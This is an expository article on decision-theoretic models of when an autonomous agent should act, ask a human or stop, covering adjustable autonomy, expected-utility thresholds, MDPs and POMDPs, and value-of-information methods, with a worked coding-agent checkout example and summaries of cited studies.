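# When an autonomous agent should hand a decision to a human: decision-theoretic models

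## What it means for an agent to hand over a decision

Adjustable autonomy is an agent's ability to change, while it runs, which decisions it makes itself and which it leaves to a person. An agent is any system, such as a program or a robot, that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. Researchers took up the question of when an agent should leave a decision to a person in the 1990s, for calendar assistants, robots and space missions. The question has come up again with agents built on language models, which write code and handle purchases with little supervision. Much of the work uses decision theory, the mathematics of choosing among actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

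Suppose a coding agent is building the checkout page of an online shop, and its instructions do not specify whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows this case in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The agent has paused to ask a person, who also has a second agent's question to answer. The agent has four options. It can act, by picking the likelier rule and writing the code. It can ask. It can wait, working on parts of the checkout that do not depend on the rule, in case the answer turns up in the old tests or the issue history. Or it can stop, leave the discounts out and report why.

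Situations like this are more common when people run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10 percent of Codex users have three or more agents working in parallel at some point each week. In the week before June 11, 2026, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI ran no agents in parallel, while 28.6 percent of the company's own staff ran five or more at some point. At Anthropic, agent hours in interactive use outnumbered employees' hours 6 to 1 by August, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck for what the agents produce. Both companies sell these agents and use them far more heavily than their customers do, so their staff figures are a better guide to future use than to typical use today.

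### Four quantities

Whether the coding agent should write the code or send the question to a person depends on four things: how likely the agent is to pick the right rule, how likely the person is to give the right one, how long the person takes to answer, and how harmful errors, interruptions and delays are. Every model of handover needs a value for each of these. Designers often assume values for one or two, and readers can start looking for where a model will fail by checking those assumptions.

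Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, developed their model for office assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group. They combine the chance that a person or agent decides correctly with the harm from a wrong decision into one number, the expected quality of that decider's decision. The model also includes a probability distribution over when the answer arrives, and the harm from waiting, which grows until a deadline and then stops growing. The agent can also accept some loss to change the schedule, for instance by postponing the meeting, which gives it more time to get an answer. A lone coding agent rarely has this option.

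Wang and colleagues instead assume that the human is always right and is available in each period with a fixed probability *a*, so the average wait is 1/*a* periods. They split the penalty for interruption into one part for notifying the person and another for the time the person spends answering. This split changes what an agent should do, because an agent that finds the answer by itself and withdraws its question incurs only the notification penalty.

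### Handing over and asking

An agent hands over a decision when it lets someone else make it, whereas an agent that asks for information or approval keeps the task. If the coding agent leaves the choice of discount rule to the developer, the developer's choice is final, and the quality of the outcome depends on the developer's judgment. The agent could instead ask which rule applies. In some models it must follow the answer, so asking differs from handing over mainly in who carries on with the work. In others the answer is evidence, and the agent may still decide against it.

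Handing over a decision can be less accurate than treating the human's answer as evidence. Suppose the agent puts 95 percent probability on one rule, and developers get such questions right 90 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the agent's. Handing over lowers accuracy to 90 percent. Treating the answer as evidence keeps it at 95 percent, because even if the developer disagreed, the agent would still put about 68 percent on its original rule (Bayes' rule weighs 0.95 × 0.1 against 0.05 × 0.9) and would act on it. This result depends on the 95 percent being accurate. An agent that states 95 percent but is right only 70 percent of the time would also overrule the developer, when it should accept the developer's answer.

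The literature uses these terms more loosely than they are defined here. Scerri and colleagues use "ask" for the action by which their assistant gives the decision to its user, which is a handover, and they list input "without transferring total control" as a future extension. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the agent always keeps the task. While its question is pending, it works on other parts of the task and keeps searching the records. An agent with plenty of other work therefore loses little time waiting for the answer, which is a reason to ask early.

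### Expected utility

Expected utility is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability and summed. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

Suppose a wrong discount rule at the checkout costs the shop 100 dollars in refunds and rework, and the agent has an 80 percent chance of picking the right one. Acting then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = −20. The developer is right 95 percent of the time, which cuts the expected loss from error to 5 dollars, but the interruption costs 4 dollars and every ten minutes of delay costs another dollar. If the developer takes 40 minutes on average, handing over has an expected utility of −5 − 4 − 4 = −13, which is better than acting. If the developer takes 200 minutes on average, the delay costs 20 dollars, the total falls to −29, and the agent should write the code itself.

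Leaving the discounts out costs 30 dollars in lost sales and is not the best option in either case. It becomes the best option only when the agent is often wrong and handing over means a long wait. For example, if the agent's chance of being right drops to 60 percent and the average wait rises to 250 minutes, acting is worth −40 dollars, handing over −34, and leaving the discounts out −30.

The average wait was enough here because every ten minutes of delay added the same wait cost. Often, each further ten minutes adds more than the last. For example, ten people kept waiting in a meeting room eventually also miss whatever comes next, so one three-hour wait for a reply can do more damage than many short ones. Scerri and colleagues therefore define the utility of a decision at time *t* as the expected quality of the decider's choice minus the wait cost by that time, EU(*t*) = EQ(*t*) − W(*t*),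 and average it over the response-time distribution.

### Markov decision processes and policies

In practice the agent can look again after ten minutes, which a single comparison leaves out. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this kind of repeated choice. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another). "Markov" means that each action's probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the process got there.

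Three states are enough for the checkout: agent in control, human asked, decision made. Time runs in steps of ten minutes.

- With the agent in control, it can decide, which ends the process in "decision made" with a reward of −20. Or it can hand over, which costs 4 and leads to "human asked".
- With the human asked, the agent can wait one step, which costs 1. With probability 0.25 the developer answers and the process ends, with an expected loss of 5 from error. Otherwise nothing changes. The agent can also take the decision back and be in control again.
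- Once someone has made the decision, nothing further happens.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, and a process this small can be solved with a line of algebra. The value V of waiting in "human asked" until an answer comes satisfies V = −1 + 0.25 × (−5) + 0.75 × V, so V = −9. Subtracting the 4 dollars for the interruption gives −13 for handing over, the same figure as before, compared with −20 for deciding at once. The best policy is therefore to hand over and wait until an answer comes.

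Waiting "as long as it takes" is a troubling policy, because nothing in this process can give the agent a reason to take the decision back. The chance of an answer in the next ten minutes is 0.25 after one step without an answer and still 0.25 after thirty. The agent can't even follow a rule like "wait half an hour, then decide", because the three states don't record time. Scerri and colleagues use states that record who has control, whether that person or agent has responded, and what time it is, up to the deadline. At each step the agent can transfer control to any available decider, wait, or give up some utility for a schedule change that moves the clock back. Its total utility is the expected quality of the decision when one arrives, after subtracting the wait cost of every interval that passes without one. Under a policy over those states, the agent can hand over the decision, take it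 back and hand it over again. They call this kind of plan a transfer-of-control strategy.

### When the agent cannot see the state

An agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in, but an agent working with people often does not. Scerri and colleagues give the example of an agent that transfers control by email and may not know whether the user has read the message. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers this case. The true state is hidden, so the agent keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. A policy gives an action for every belief.

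The state "human asked" can be split into two equally likely hidden states, one in which the developer is at her desk and one in which she has left for the day. She answers within any ten minutes with probability 0.5 if she is at her desk, and never if she has left. The chance of an answer in the first ten minutes is still 0.25, but silence is now evidence that she has left. The probability that she is at her desk falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after ten minutes without a reply, to 1/5 after twenty, and to 1/9 after thirty. Waiting another ten minutes is worth the dollar it costs only while that probability is above roughly 0.13, so the best policy is for the agent to wait half an hour and then take the decision back.

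The value of handing over also drops, to −19.81 under this policy. That is barely better than the −20 for deciding immediately, and well below the −13 from the three-state MDP. The two models have the same first ten minutes and the same penalties, and differ only in that the three-state MDP leaves out the possibility that the developer isn't there at all.

Beliefs make POMDPs expensive to solve, since there are infinitely many of them, but sometimes a belief shrinks to something simple. In the model of Wang and colleagues the agent does not know whether the missing requirement is in the records at all. If *p* is the prior probability that it is, and α the probability that one search finds it when it is there, then after *k* failed searches the next one succeeds with probability

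*p*α(1 − α)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, that is 30 percent for the first search, about 21 for the second and 14 for the third. The number of failures captures everything the agent has learned from searching, so it can stand in for the belief, and the problem becomes an ordinary dynamic program with a finite number of states.

### Adjustable autonomy and its early triggers

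Scerri and colleagues define adjustable autonomy as entities "dynamically varying their own autonomy" by transferring decision-making control to other entities in key situations, typically from agents to human users. In their model, an agent has a role in a team's joint activity, and that role requires a decision that any of several entities could make, usually including the agent itself. Constraints tie the agent's role to everyone else's. For the meeting assistant, the decision is whether its user will attend at the scheduled time, either the user or the assistant can make it, and the constraint is that the attendees arrive together. The agent chooses the handovers and schedule changes that maximize the expected utility of the whole team, including the people waiting in the room. It can't be sure whether or when an answer will come, or how good it will be.

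Earlier researchers had mostly looked for a trigger, a condition under which the agent should let go, and Scerri and colleagues review four:

- Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel transferred control when the expected utility of doing so was higher than that of an autonomous decision.
- Gunderson and Martin used uncertainty alone, so that the agent gave up control whenever its uncertainty was high.
- Dorais and colleagues transferred control when a wrong autonomous decision could do significant harm.
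- Ferguson, Allen and Miller did so when the agent lacked the capability to make the decision.

In the checkout example, the simpler triggers can make an agent hand over a decision when acting would lose less on average. An uncertainty trigger treats an agent that is 80 percent sure the same way whether a mistake costs 100 dollars or 5. At 5 dollars, acting loses 1 dollar on average, while handing over loses 8.25, nearly all of it from interruption and delay. A harm trigger ignores how likely a mistake is. If a mistake costs 100 dollars but the agent is right 99 times in 100, acting again loses 1 dollar on average, while handing over loses 13. When the agent lacks the capability to make the decision, the choice to hand over is easy, at least as long as somebody is there to take it.

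Expected utility handles all of these examples because it combines the stakes and the probabilities. Scerri and colleagues still object to its earlier use. Each of the four approaches makes the agent either act or hand over the decision and wait, and earlier work commonly assumed that whoever receives a decision makes it promptly. To test their objection, they recast LookOut, Horvitz's calendar assistant, in their own model. When waiting costs nothing, their model gives the same choice as Horvitz's. When the cost of waiting rises fast enough, the best option changes even though the probability that the user wants help stays the same.

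## Act, ask or stop: comparing expected costs

The choice between acting and asking is simplest when the person answers at once and is always right. The agent then needs three numbers: its chance *p* of being right, the cost *c_w* of an error that nobody catches, and the cost *c_l* of the person's time. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *c_w* on average, and asking costs *c_l* every time. Asking is therefore cheaper when *c_l* < (1 − *p*) × *c_w*, which rearranges to

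*p* < 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove this as a theorem in *Act or Escalate?* A language model makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a guest will cancel a hotel booking. It then either acts on the prediction or passes the case to a person, whose judgment counts as the right answer. How sure the model must be to act depends only on the ratio of the cost of an error to the cost of the person's time. If an error costs four times as much, the model should act when it is at least 75 percent sure, and if it costs twenty times as much, at least 95 percent. The proof requires *p* to be accurate. It also requires errors to cost more than asking, since otherwise the agent should never ask.

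A threshold that is slightly off does little harm, because acting and asking have the same expected cost at the correct threshold. The harm from a wrong choice grows as the agent's confidence gets further from that point. Suppose an error costs four times as much as asking, so the correct threshold is 75 percent, but the agent uses 90. When it is 76 percent sure, it spends 1 unit of the person's time to avoid an expected error cost of 0.96. When it is 89 percent sure, it spends the same unit to avoid 0.44.

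In the checkout example, a wrong discount rule costs 100 dollars and an interruption costs 4 dollars. If the developer answers promptly and is always right, the agent should ask unless it is at least 96 percent sure its rule is right. If a wrong rule cost only 5 dollars, the agent should ask only when it is less than 20 percent sure.

A similar rule applies when there is nobody to ask and the agent can only answer or stop. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −λ, and no answer 0. Answering is better than stopping when *p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > λ/(1 + λ). *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies this rule, which it credits to a 1970 paper by Chow, to an agent that turns clinical questions into database queries. For λ of 1, 4 and 9, the agent must be more than 50, 80 and 90 percent sure. This is the same formula as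 before, with costs measured relative to a right answer, so that stopping costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 1 + λ.

### Two thresholds in LookOut

An agent that can act, ask or do nothing needs two probability thresholds. Horvitz described them in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, his calendar assistant for Microsoft Outlook. Whenever the user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting or look at the calendar. LookOut did nothing if the estimate was below the lower threshold, asked the user if it was between the two, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was above the upper one.

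Horvitz begins with only two options, acting (A) and not acting (¬A). The user either has the goal in question (G) or does not (¬G), so there are four possible outcomes, each with a utility between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability of the goal given the message,

EU(act) = *p* × u(A,G) + (1 − *p*) × u(A,¬G)

EU(do nothing) = *p* × u(¬A,G) + (1 − *p*) × u(¬A,¬G).

The expected utilities of acting and not acting are straight lines in *p*, and they cross at the threshold *p\** = *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) is the harm from unwanted help and *b* = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G) is the benefit of wanted help.

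Suppose helping a user who wants help is worth 1, and so is leaving alone a user who doesn't. Unwanted help and missed help are each worth 0.4. Then *a* and *b* are both 0.6, and LookOut should act when *p* is above 0.5. Horvitz points out that the user's situation changes these values. If the user is concentrating on something else, unwanted help might be worth only 0.1, which raises the threshold to 0.6. If the user is in a hurry, missed help might be worth only 0.1, which lowers the threshold to 0.4.

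Asking adds a third line. A user who wants help loses a little by having to answer first, and a user who does not want help usually minds a question less than an appointment form. Suppose asking is worth 0.9 to someone who wants help and 0.8 to someone who doesn't. Its line then crosses the line for doing nothing at about *p* = 0.29 and the line for acting at *p* = 0.8, so LookOut should do nothing below 0.29, ask between those values, and act above 0.8. At *p* = 0.5, asking is worth 0.85 and each of the other two options is worth 0.7. If asking were worth 0.2 less to both kinds of user, it would never be the best option.

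LookOut came with default utilities. If users changed them, the program recalculated its thresholds. Users could also set the thresholds for asking and acting directly. Horvitz notes that a threshold set this way still implies utilities. For example, if acting and doing nothing are the only options, someone who sets the threshold for acting at 0.9 is treating unwanted help as nine times as harmful as wanted help is beneficial.

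Other parts of the design made mistakes less disruptive. If LookOut could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it displayed the relevant week instead of guessing. If a user ignored its question, it apologized and withdrew, waiting longer when the user was more likely to want help. A question that goes away by itself disturbs a busy user less, so asking is the best option over a wider range of probabilities.

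### A worked example with gains and losses

Suppose the shop's coding agent has finished a change to the checkout page and could put it live. A good change gains 10, a bad one loses 40, and stopping, which leaves the page as it is, gives 0. The chance that the change is good is *p*. A developer can check it at a cost of *c*, and her check is perfect, so a good change goes live and a bad one does not. The three options are worth:

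- Act: 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40
- Ask: 10*p* − *c*
- Stop: 0

If the agent can't ask the developer, it should act when *p* is above 0.8. If it can, it should ask when *p* is between *c*/10 and 1 − *c*/40. Below that range stopping is better, and above it acting is better. If a check costs *c* = 2, the range runs from 0.2 to 0.95.

| Chance that the change is good | Act | Ask (*c* = 2) | Stop | Best option |
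|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −35 | −1 | 0 | Stop |
| 0.50 | −15 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 5 | 7 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 0 | Act |

At *p* = 0.9 the agent would gain on average by acting alone, but it would gain more by checking first. A check would confirm the planned action nine times in ten and prevent a loss of 40 the other time, so it saves 4 on average and costs 2.

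The upper limit, 1 − *c*/40, is the threshold that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive, with an error cost of 40. Their model has no lower limit because the person always supplies a right answer that is worth having. Here the developer can only approve the change or block it, so when the change is probably bad, dropping it without asking is better than incurring the cost of asking her.

The range of probabilities in which asking is best shrinks as the cost of a check rises. It runs from 0.4 to 0.9 when a check costs 4, and from 0.6 to 0.85 when it costs 6. At a cost of 8, the two limits meet at 0.8. The lower limit moves four times as fast as the upper one, because a check on a change the agent would otherwise drop can gain at most 10, while a check on one it would otherwise make can prevent a loss of 40. A check is worth most at 0.8, where acting and stopping are equally good. Its value there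 is 8, so asking is not worthwhile at any probability if a check costs more than that.

### Why a fixed confidence threshold fails

A simpler design gives the agent one threshold for every decision, such as "ask when less than 90 percent sure". That is close to the correct threshold of 95 percent in the example with a check cost of 2, but like any trigger based on uncertainty alone, it fails when the stakes vary. If a bad change loses 4 instead of 40, the agent should act whenever *p* is above 0.5. At *p* = 0.85 the rule makes it ask, for an expected value of 6.5, when acting would give 7.9. If a bad change loses 4,000, the agent should act only when *p* is above 0.9995. At *p* = 0.95 the rule makes it act, for an expected loss of 190.5, when asking would give an expected value of 7.5.

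The threshold for answering can change even when the question stays the same. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave language models multiple-choice exam questions under several scoring schemes, with 0 points for refusing to answer. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, a model should answer only if it is at least 89 percent sure. With 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, 11 percent is enough, so even a random guess among the four choices scores better on average than refusing. Models do not always respond to stakes stated in the prompt. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models that almost never declined to answer, whether the penalty for an error was 1 point or 100.

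Doctors who suspect tuberculosis also choose between acting (treating), checking (running a test) and doing neither. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews estimates of how likely the disease must be before treatment is better than no treatment. In one study, Boyles and colleagues inferred this threshold from South African clinicians' choices about hypothetical patients who also had HIV. It was about 80 percent for a stable hospital patient, 3.4 percent for an unstable one, and close to zero for an unstable patient who might have tuberculous meningitis. Delaying treatment was far more dangerous for the sicker patients.

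The review also gives a reason to be wary of letting people choose a threshold directly, as LookOut did. Health workers in Rwanda said that they would treat at a probability of 52.5 percent. When researchers calculated the threshold from the same workers' estimates of the harms involved, it was between 2.8 and 11.9 percent, and the higher figure included cost and regret. A larger group in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh gave 25 percent, against calculated values of 2 to 6 percent. Clinicians may consider a death caused by unnecessary treatment worse than one caused by missing the disease. If so, the calculation leaves out something they care about. They may also be bad at combining several harms and probabilities in their heads, in which case the calculated figure is the better guide. An agent's designers must likewise decide which figure to use when a manager asks for a 90 percent threshold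 but describes costs that imply 60 percent.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested agents that asked questions until their stated confidence reached a fixed threshold, then answered. The tasks were guessing an animal, for a reward of 1, and diagnosing a patient, for a reward of 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best threshold tried was 0.9 when each question cost 0.01 or 0.02, but 0.5 when each cost 0.10. When each question cost 0.20, asking nothing was better than using any of the thresholds. With GPT-4.1, however, 0.9 was the best of three thresholds at costs of both 0.01 and 0.05.

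### What the rule omits

The example assumes that the developer answers immediately, makes no mistakes, and settles the matter with one answer. If she approved one in ten bad changes, the value of asking at *p* = 0.9 would fall from 7 to 6.6. If instead waiting for her raised the total cost of a check from 2 to more than 4, the agent should act without asking.

The cost of asking also depends on when the agent asks. Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues (*Models of Attention in Computing and Communication*, 2003) built a notification system that estimated how busy a person was from their calendar, the sound in the room and the position of their head. For each message, the system weighed the benefit of alerting the person now, rather than letting them find the message later, against the cost of the disruption. The paper also describes bounded deferral, in which a device holds a message until a good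 moment but delivers it before a deadline. Suppose asking the developer costs 6 during a meeting and 2 afterwards. At *p* = 0.9, asking now is worth 3 and acting is worth 5. Asking after the meeting is worth 7 minus the cost of the delay, so it is the best option if the delay costs less than 2.

In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent can search the records before it asks. It asks after a threshold number of failed searches, which depends on the notification penalty. In their numerical example, the agent asks at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

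Many questions only partly resolve the agent's uncertainty. In the animal game, with a question cost of 0.05 and a reward of 1, the cost ratio alone would make the agent keep asking until it was 95 percent sure. That would be right if the next answer revealed the animal. In a game that Dong and colleagues describe, the agent had already guessed the animal correctly after eight questions, at 55 percent confidence, but with a threshold of 0.9 it kept asking until the seventeenth. Whether another yes-or-no question is worth its cost depends on how likely the answer is to change the guess, which is what value of information measures.

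The rule also assumes that each decision is the last. The clinical database agent in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence* can abandon a question partway through, which saves computing time but sometimes discards an answer that would have passed the threshold at the end. The scoring rule does not account for the time saved, so it cannot determine when to quit, and the developers set that point by experiment.

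Finally, an agent that compares expected costs will act without approval if it is confident enough, however serious the possible loss, because the upper limit of 1 − *c*/40 is below 1 whenever a check costs anything. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to agents built on language models and argues that permission should not be treated as a cost that a large enough benefit can outweigh. Its agent considers only actions that it has verified permission to take, which always include doing nothing. The framework also limits how likely a severe loss may be, and the agent chooses among the remaining actions by expected utility.

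## What a human's answer is worth

When a change to the checkout page was 90 percent likely to be good, the developer's check was worth 4 on average. That figure is the check's value of information: how much the expected utility of the agent's best decision rises when it learns an answer before deciding. Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard worked out the theory in the 1960s. A good change still gains 10, a bad one loses 40 and stopping gives 0, and the calculation takes four steps:

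1. Find the value of deciding now. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 and stopping is worth 0, so the best decision is worth 5.
2. Find the value of the best decision after each possible answer. If the developer approves, the agent acts and gains 10. If she objects, it stops and gets 0.
3. Weight those values by how likely each answer is, and subtract the value of deciding now. That gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and 9 − 5 = 4.
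4. Subtract the cost of the question. A check costs 2, which leaves a net value of 2, so the agent should ask.

Let *b* be the agent's belief, V(*b*) the expected utility of its best action under that belief, and *b_y* its belief after hearing answer *y* to question *q*. Then

VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y* | *q*, *b*) × V(*b_y*) − V(*b*),

and the agent should ask when VoI(*q*) is greater than the question's cost.

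### Answers that change nothing

However uncertain the agent is, an answer is worth nothing if it wouldn't change what the agent does. Suppose the change is as likely to be bad as good, and the agent can ask whether a similar change worked on the old site. A yes would raise *p* to 0.7, a no would lower it to 0.3, and the two answers are equally likely. The agent should act only when *p* is above 0.8, so it would stop either way and the question is worth 0.

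The answer would still reduce the agent's uncertainty by about 0.12 bits on average, where an even chance counts as 1 bit. Some agents choose their questions by this measure, called expected information gain. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with choosing by value of information. The agent received a question with several possible meanings, could ask a simulated user for clarification, and earned a score between 0 and 1 for its final answer. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the version that used information gain asked up to nine questions per conversation and never scored above 0.54. The version that used value of information scored slightly higher, 0.55, with between five and six questions. The same model scored 0.54 with 3.8 questions when given an ordinary prompt to reason before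 each step.

Before subtracting the cost of asking, an answer is never worth less than zero, because the agent can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this from two facts. First, the agent's possible updated beliefs average out to its current belief (here 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5). Second, the value of the best option, plotted against *p*, is made of straight lines that bend only upward, so the average of the values at two beliefs is at least the value at their average. The proof requires that the question change what the agent knows but not its possible actions or their payoffs.

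### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues turned the formula into a procedure that an agent runs while it works, without extra training. The designers supply the possible final actions, the utility of each, the cost of a question and a maximum number of questions. At each turn, the language model assigns a probability to every hypothesis, such as each of 15 diseases. It proposes a few closed questions, five at a time in the guessing games. For each question, the model predicts the answer under every hypothesis, such as whether a patient with appendicitis would report nausea. Weighting those predictions by the hypotheses' probabilities gives the chance of each answer.

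Next, the agent adds each possible answer to the transcript in turn and has the model state its probabilities again. It uses these to calculate how good its best action would be after each answer, and then calculates the question's net value. If the best question has a net value above zero, the agent asks it, records the real answer and starts again. Otherwise it commits to the action that currently looks best.

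One of their examples shows how the agent's behavior depends on the stakes. A correct diagnosis earned 10 and each question cost 0.05. After nine answers, the model assigned a 90 percent probability to irritable bowel syndrome, which was the wrong diagnosis, and an agent with a 0.9 threshold would have stopped there. The value-of-information agent continued, because certainty could still have raised the expected reward by up to 1 and the estimated value of another question was 0.70. It stopped after the thirteenth answer, when the estimate fell to 0.04. In the animal game, where less was at stake, the estimate fell to 0.05, the cost of a question, after only eight answers.

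The experiments used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both 2025 models, on three kinds of task:

- The guessing games combined 100 possible animals with diagnoses based on real conversations between doctors and patients.
- In the flight task, the agent saw which flights a user had picked in five earlier rounds and had to predict the choice among three new ones.
- In the shopping task, the researchers removed details such as size or color from a request, and GPT-4o scored how well the purchase matched the original.

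The competing agents asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when they felt unsure, or asked until their stated confidence reached a threshold. Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned competitor in 18 of 20 conditions. The two clear losses came in the guessing games with Gemini, when questions were expensive:

| Cost per question | Best competing method | Its score | Value of information |
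|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% sure | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% sure | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% sure | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

An agent that estimates the value of its questions correctly should do at least as well on average as one that asks nothing, because it can always choose not to ask. The score of −0.96 in the last row suggests that the agent asked questions it had overvalued.

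The 18 also appears to count near-ties as matches. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, the method scored 14.14 in the guessing games, while asking 20 questions scored 14.40. The largest reported margin, 1.36 at a cost of 0.05, is also uncertain, because the paper's full results for the same model, games and cost show 4.05 against 3.79, a margin of 0.26. Still, the method beat confidence thresholds in most conditions and didn't need tuning for each cost. The paper reports no trial with live users and does not identify who or what answered the agent's questions.

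In this procedure the agent's action ends the conversation, but often the user can correct a mistake afterwards, so acting also brings information. If a bad change went only to a preview page and taking it down had a value of −3, acting at *p* = 0.9 would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 3 = 8.7, more than the 7 from asking first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include later corrections in the calculation. When simulated users could correct answers, their agent scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation, while the information-gain version scored 0.58 with 6.9.

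They also tested cooking tasks in which a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. The agent satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained specifically to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. In these runs, the agent's prompt included examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it satisfied 50 to 52 percent, about the same as an agent that always asked, and asked one-eleventh as many questions.

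### Questions that only help together

Both methods calculate the value of one question as if the agent had to act right after the answer. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, call this the myopic approximation. Analysts have relied on it because valuing every possible sequence of questions is intractable. It makes an agent stop asking too early when no single answer is enough to change its decision.

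Suppose again that the checkout change is as likely to be bad as good. The agent can ask two questions, at 0.5 each. The answer to each is yes with probability 0.75 if the change is good and 0.25 if it is bad, and in either case the two answers are independent. One yes raises *p* to 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the agent would still stop. Each question on its own is therefore worth 0, and an agent that looks one step ahead asks neither.

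Two yeses raise *p* to 0.9, where acting is worth 5. That happens with probability 0.3125, so the pair is worth about 1.56. The agent needs the second question only if the first answer is yes, which happens half the time, so the average deduction for asking is 0.75. Asking is therefore worth 0.81 more than stopping. An agent using the one-step calculation would not ask the first question, but after a first yes it would ask the second, which is worth 3.125 against a deduction of 0.5.

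Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, use a similar case in a proof. An agent can label an item as one of two equally likely types, gaining 1 if right and losing 3 if wrong, or leave it unlabeled for 0. Two independent observations are each right three times in four. After one observation, labeling has an expected value of 0, the same as leaving the item unlabeled. With both observations, the agent labels only when they agree, and the pair is worth 6/16.

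For some measures of information, each new observation adds less than the one before, and always picking the best next observation achieves at least about 63 percent of the best possible value. Value of information does not generally diminish this way, so picking one question at a time can miss all of the available value, as in the example. Krause and Guestrin also prove that choosing the best set of observations is intractable even in fairly simple tree-shaped models, but they give efficient algorithms for chains, such as successive temperature readings from one sensor.

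A practical remedy is to treat a short list of questions as one question with more possible answers. In the checkout example, the pair of questions then has a positive net value, so the agent asks. But a message with several questions takes longer to read and answer, so the agent needs a better measure of the burden on the human than a count. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize words beyond a set number per message. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds penalties to the count for questions that a language model scores as low in value or hard to read. The researchers validated the model's judgments against people's. The paper also limits the total number of questions an agent may ask. Under such a limit, asking a question now can prevent the agent from asking a better one later, which a one-step calculation leaves out.

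### How an answer loses value during a task

The formula compares asking now with deciding now. An agent on a long task makes many decisions, and an answer that arrives late may come after the decisions it would have changed. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple bound. Let C(*t*) be the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing information. Since the agent cannot take those actions back, an answer at time *t* is worth at most

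VoI(*t*) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(*t*)).

If an answer would raise the payoff by 4 at the start and asking lowers it by 2, asking is no longer worthwhile once more than half of the work depends on the answer.

The experiment measured the effect on 84 tasks whose instructions lacked a goal (what to deliver), an input (where the data is), a constraint (a rule to follow) or context that the agent needed. The agent could not ask for what was missing. Instead, the information arrived as a user message after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the actions the same model had needed with full instructions. In two further conditions, the agent had full instructions from the start or never received the information. Three or four models tried every task three times in each condition, for about 6,000 runs. The score is the chance that at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

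| Benchmark and missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (short tasks with software tools), goal | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (code repair), goal | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
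| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was nearly as good as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30 percent of the way through the task. In one task, the agent had to export data for a spreadsheet, and all the models produced the wrong file format without further guidance. They used the right format when they were told 10 percent of the way through, but two of the three had to discard several steps when they were told halfway. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, because agents could find some of it by exploring.

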